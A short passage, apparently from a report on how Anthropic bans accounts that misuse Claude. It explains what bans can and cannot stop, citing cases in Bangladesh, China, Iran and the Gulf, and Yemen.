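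An operation can also continue after a ban if its content is already scheduled. Closing the Claude accounts in Bangladesh would not have removed the videos already queued on YouTube. YouTube would have to remove them, which is one reason Anthropic passes information to the platforms where such material appears. In China, a local state security bureau had used Claude to write a manual on using AI for surveillance, and its staff can follow much of that manual with another company's model or one they run themselves.

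Bans are most useful when they come before an operator has a finished product. In June 2026, Anthropic closed an account being used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, probably for sale to governments. The system was still being piloted, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. A late ban can still slow an operator down, because the operator loses the model's help with repairing and improving its software. The group in Yemen turned to Claude within hours of its failed rocket test, and now has to find the next fault by itself or with another model.
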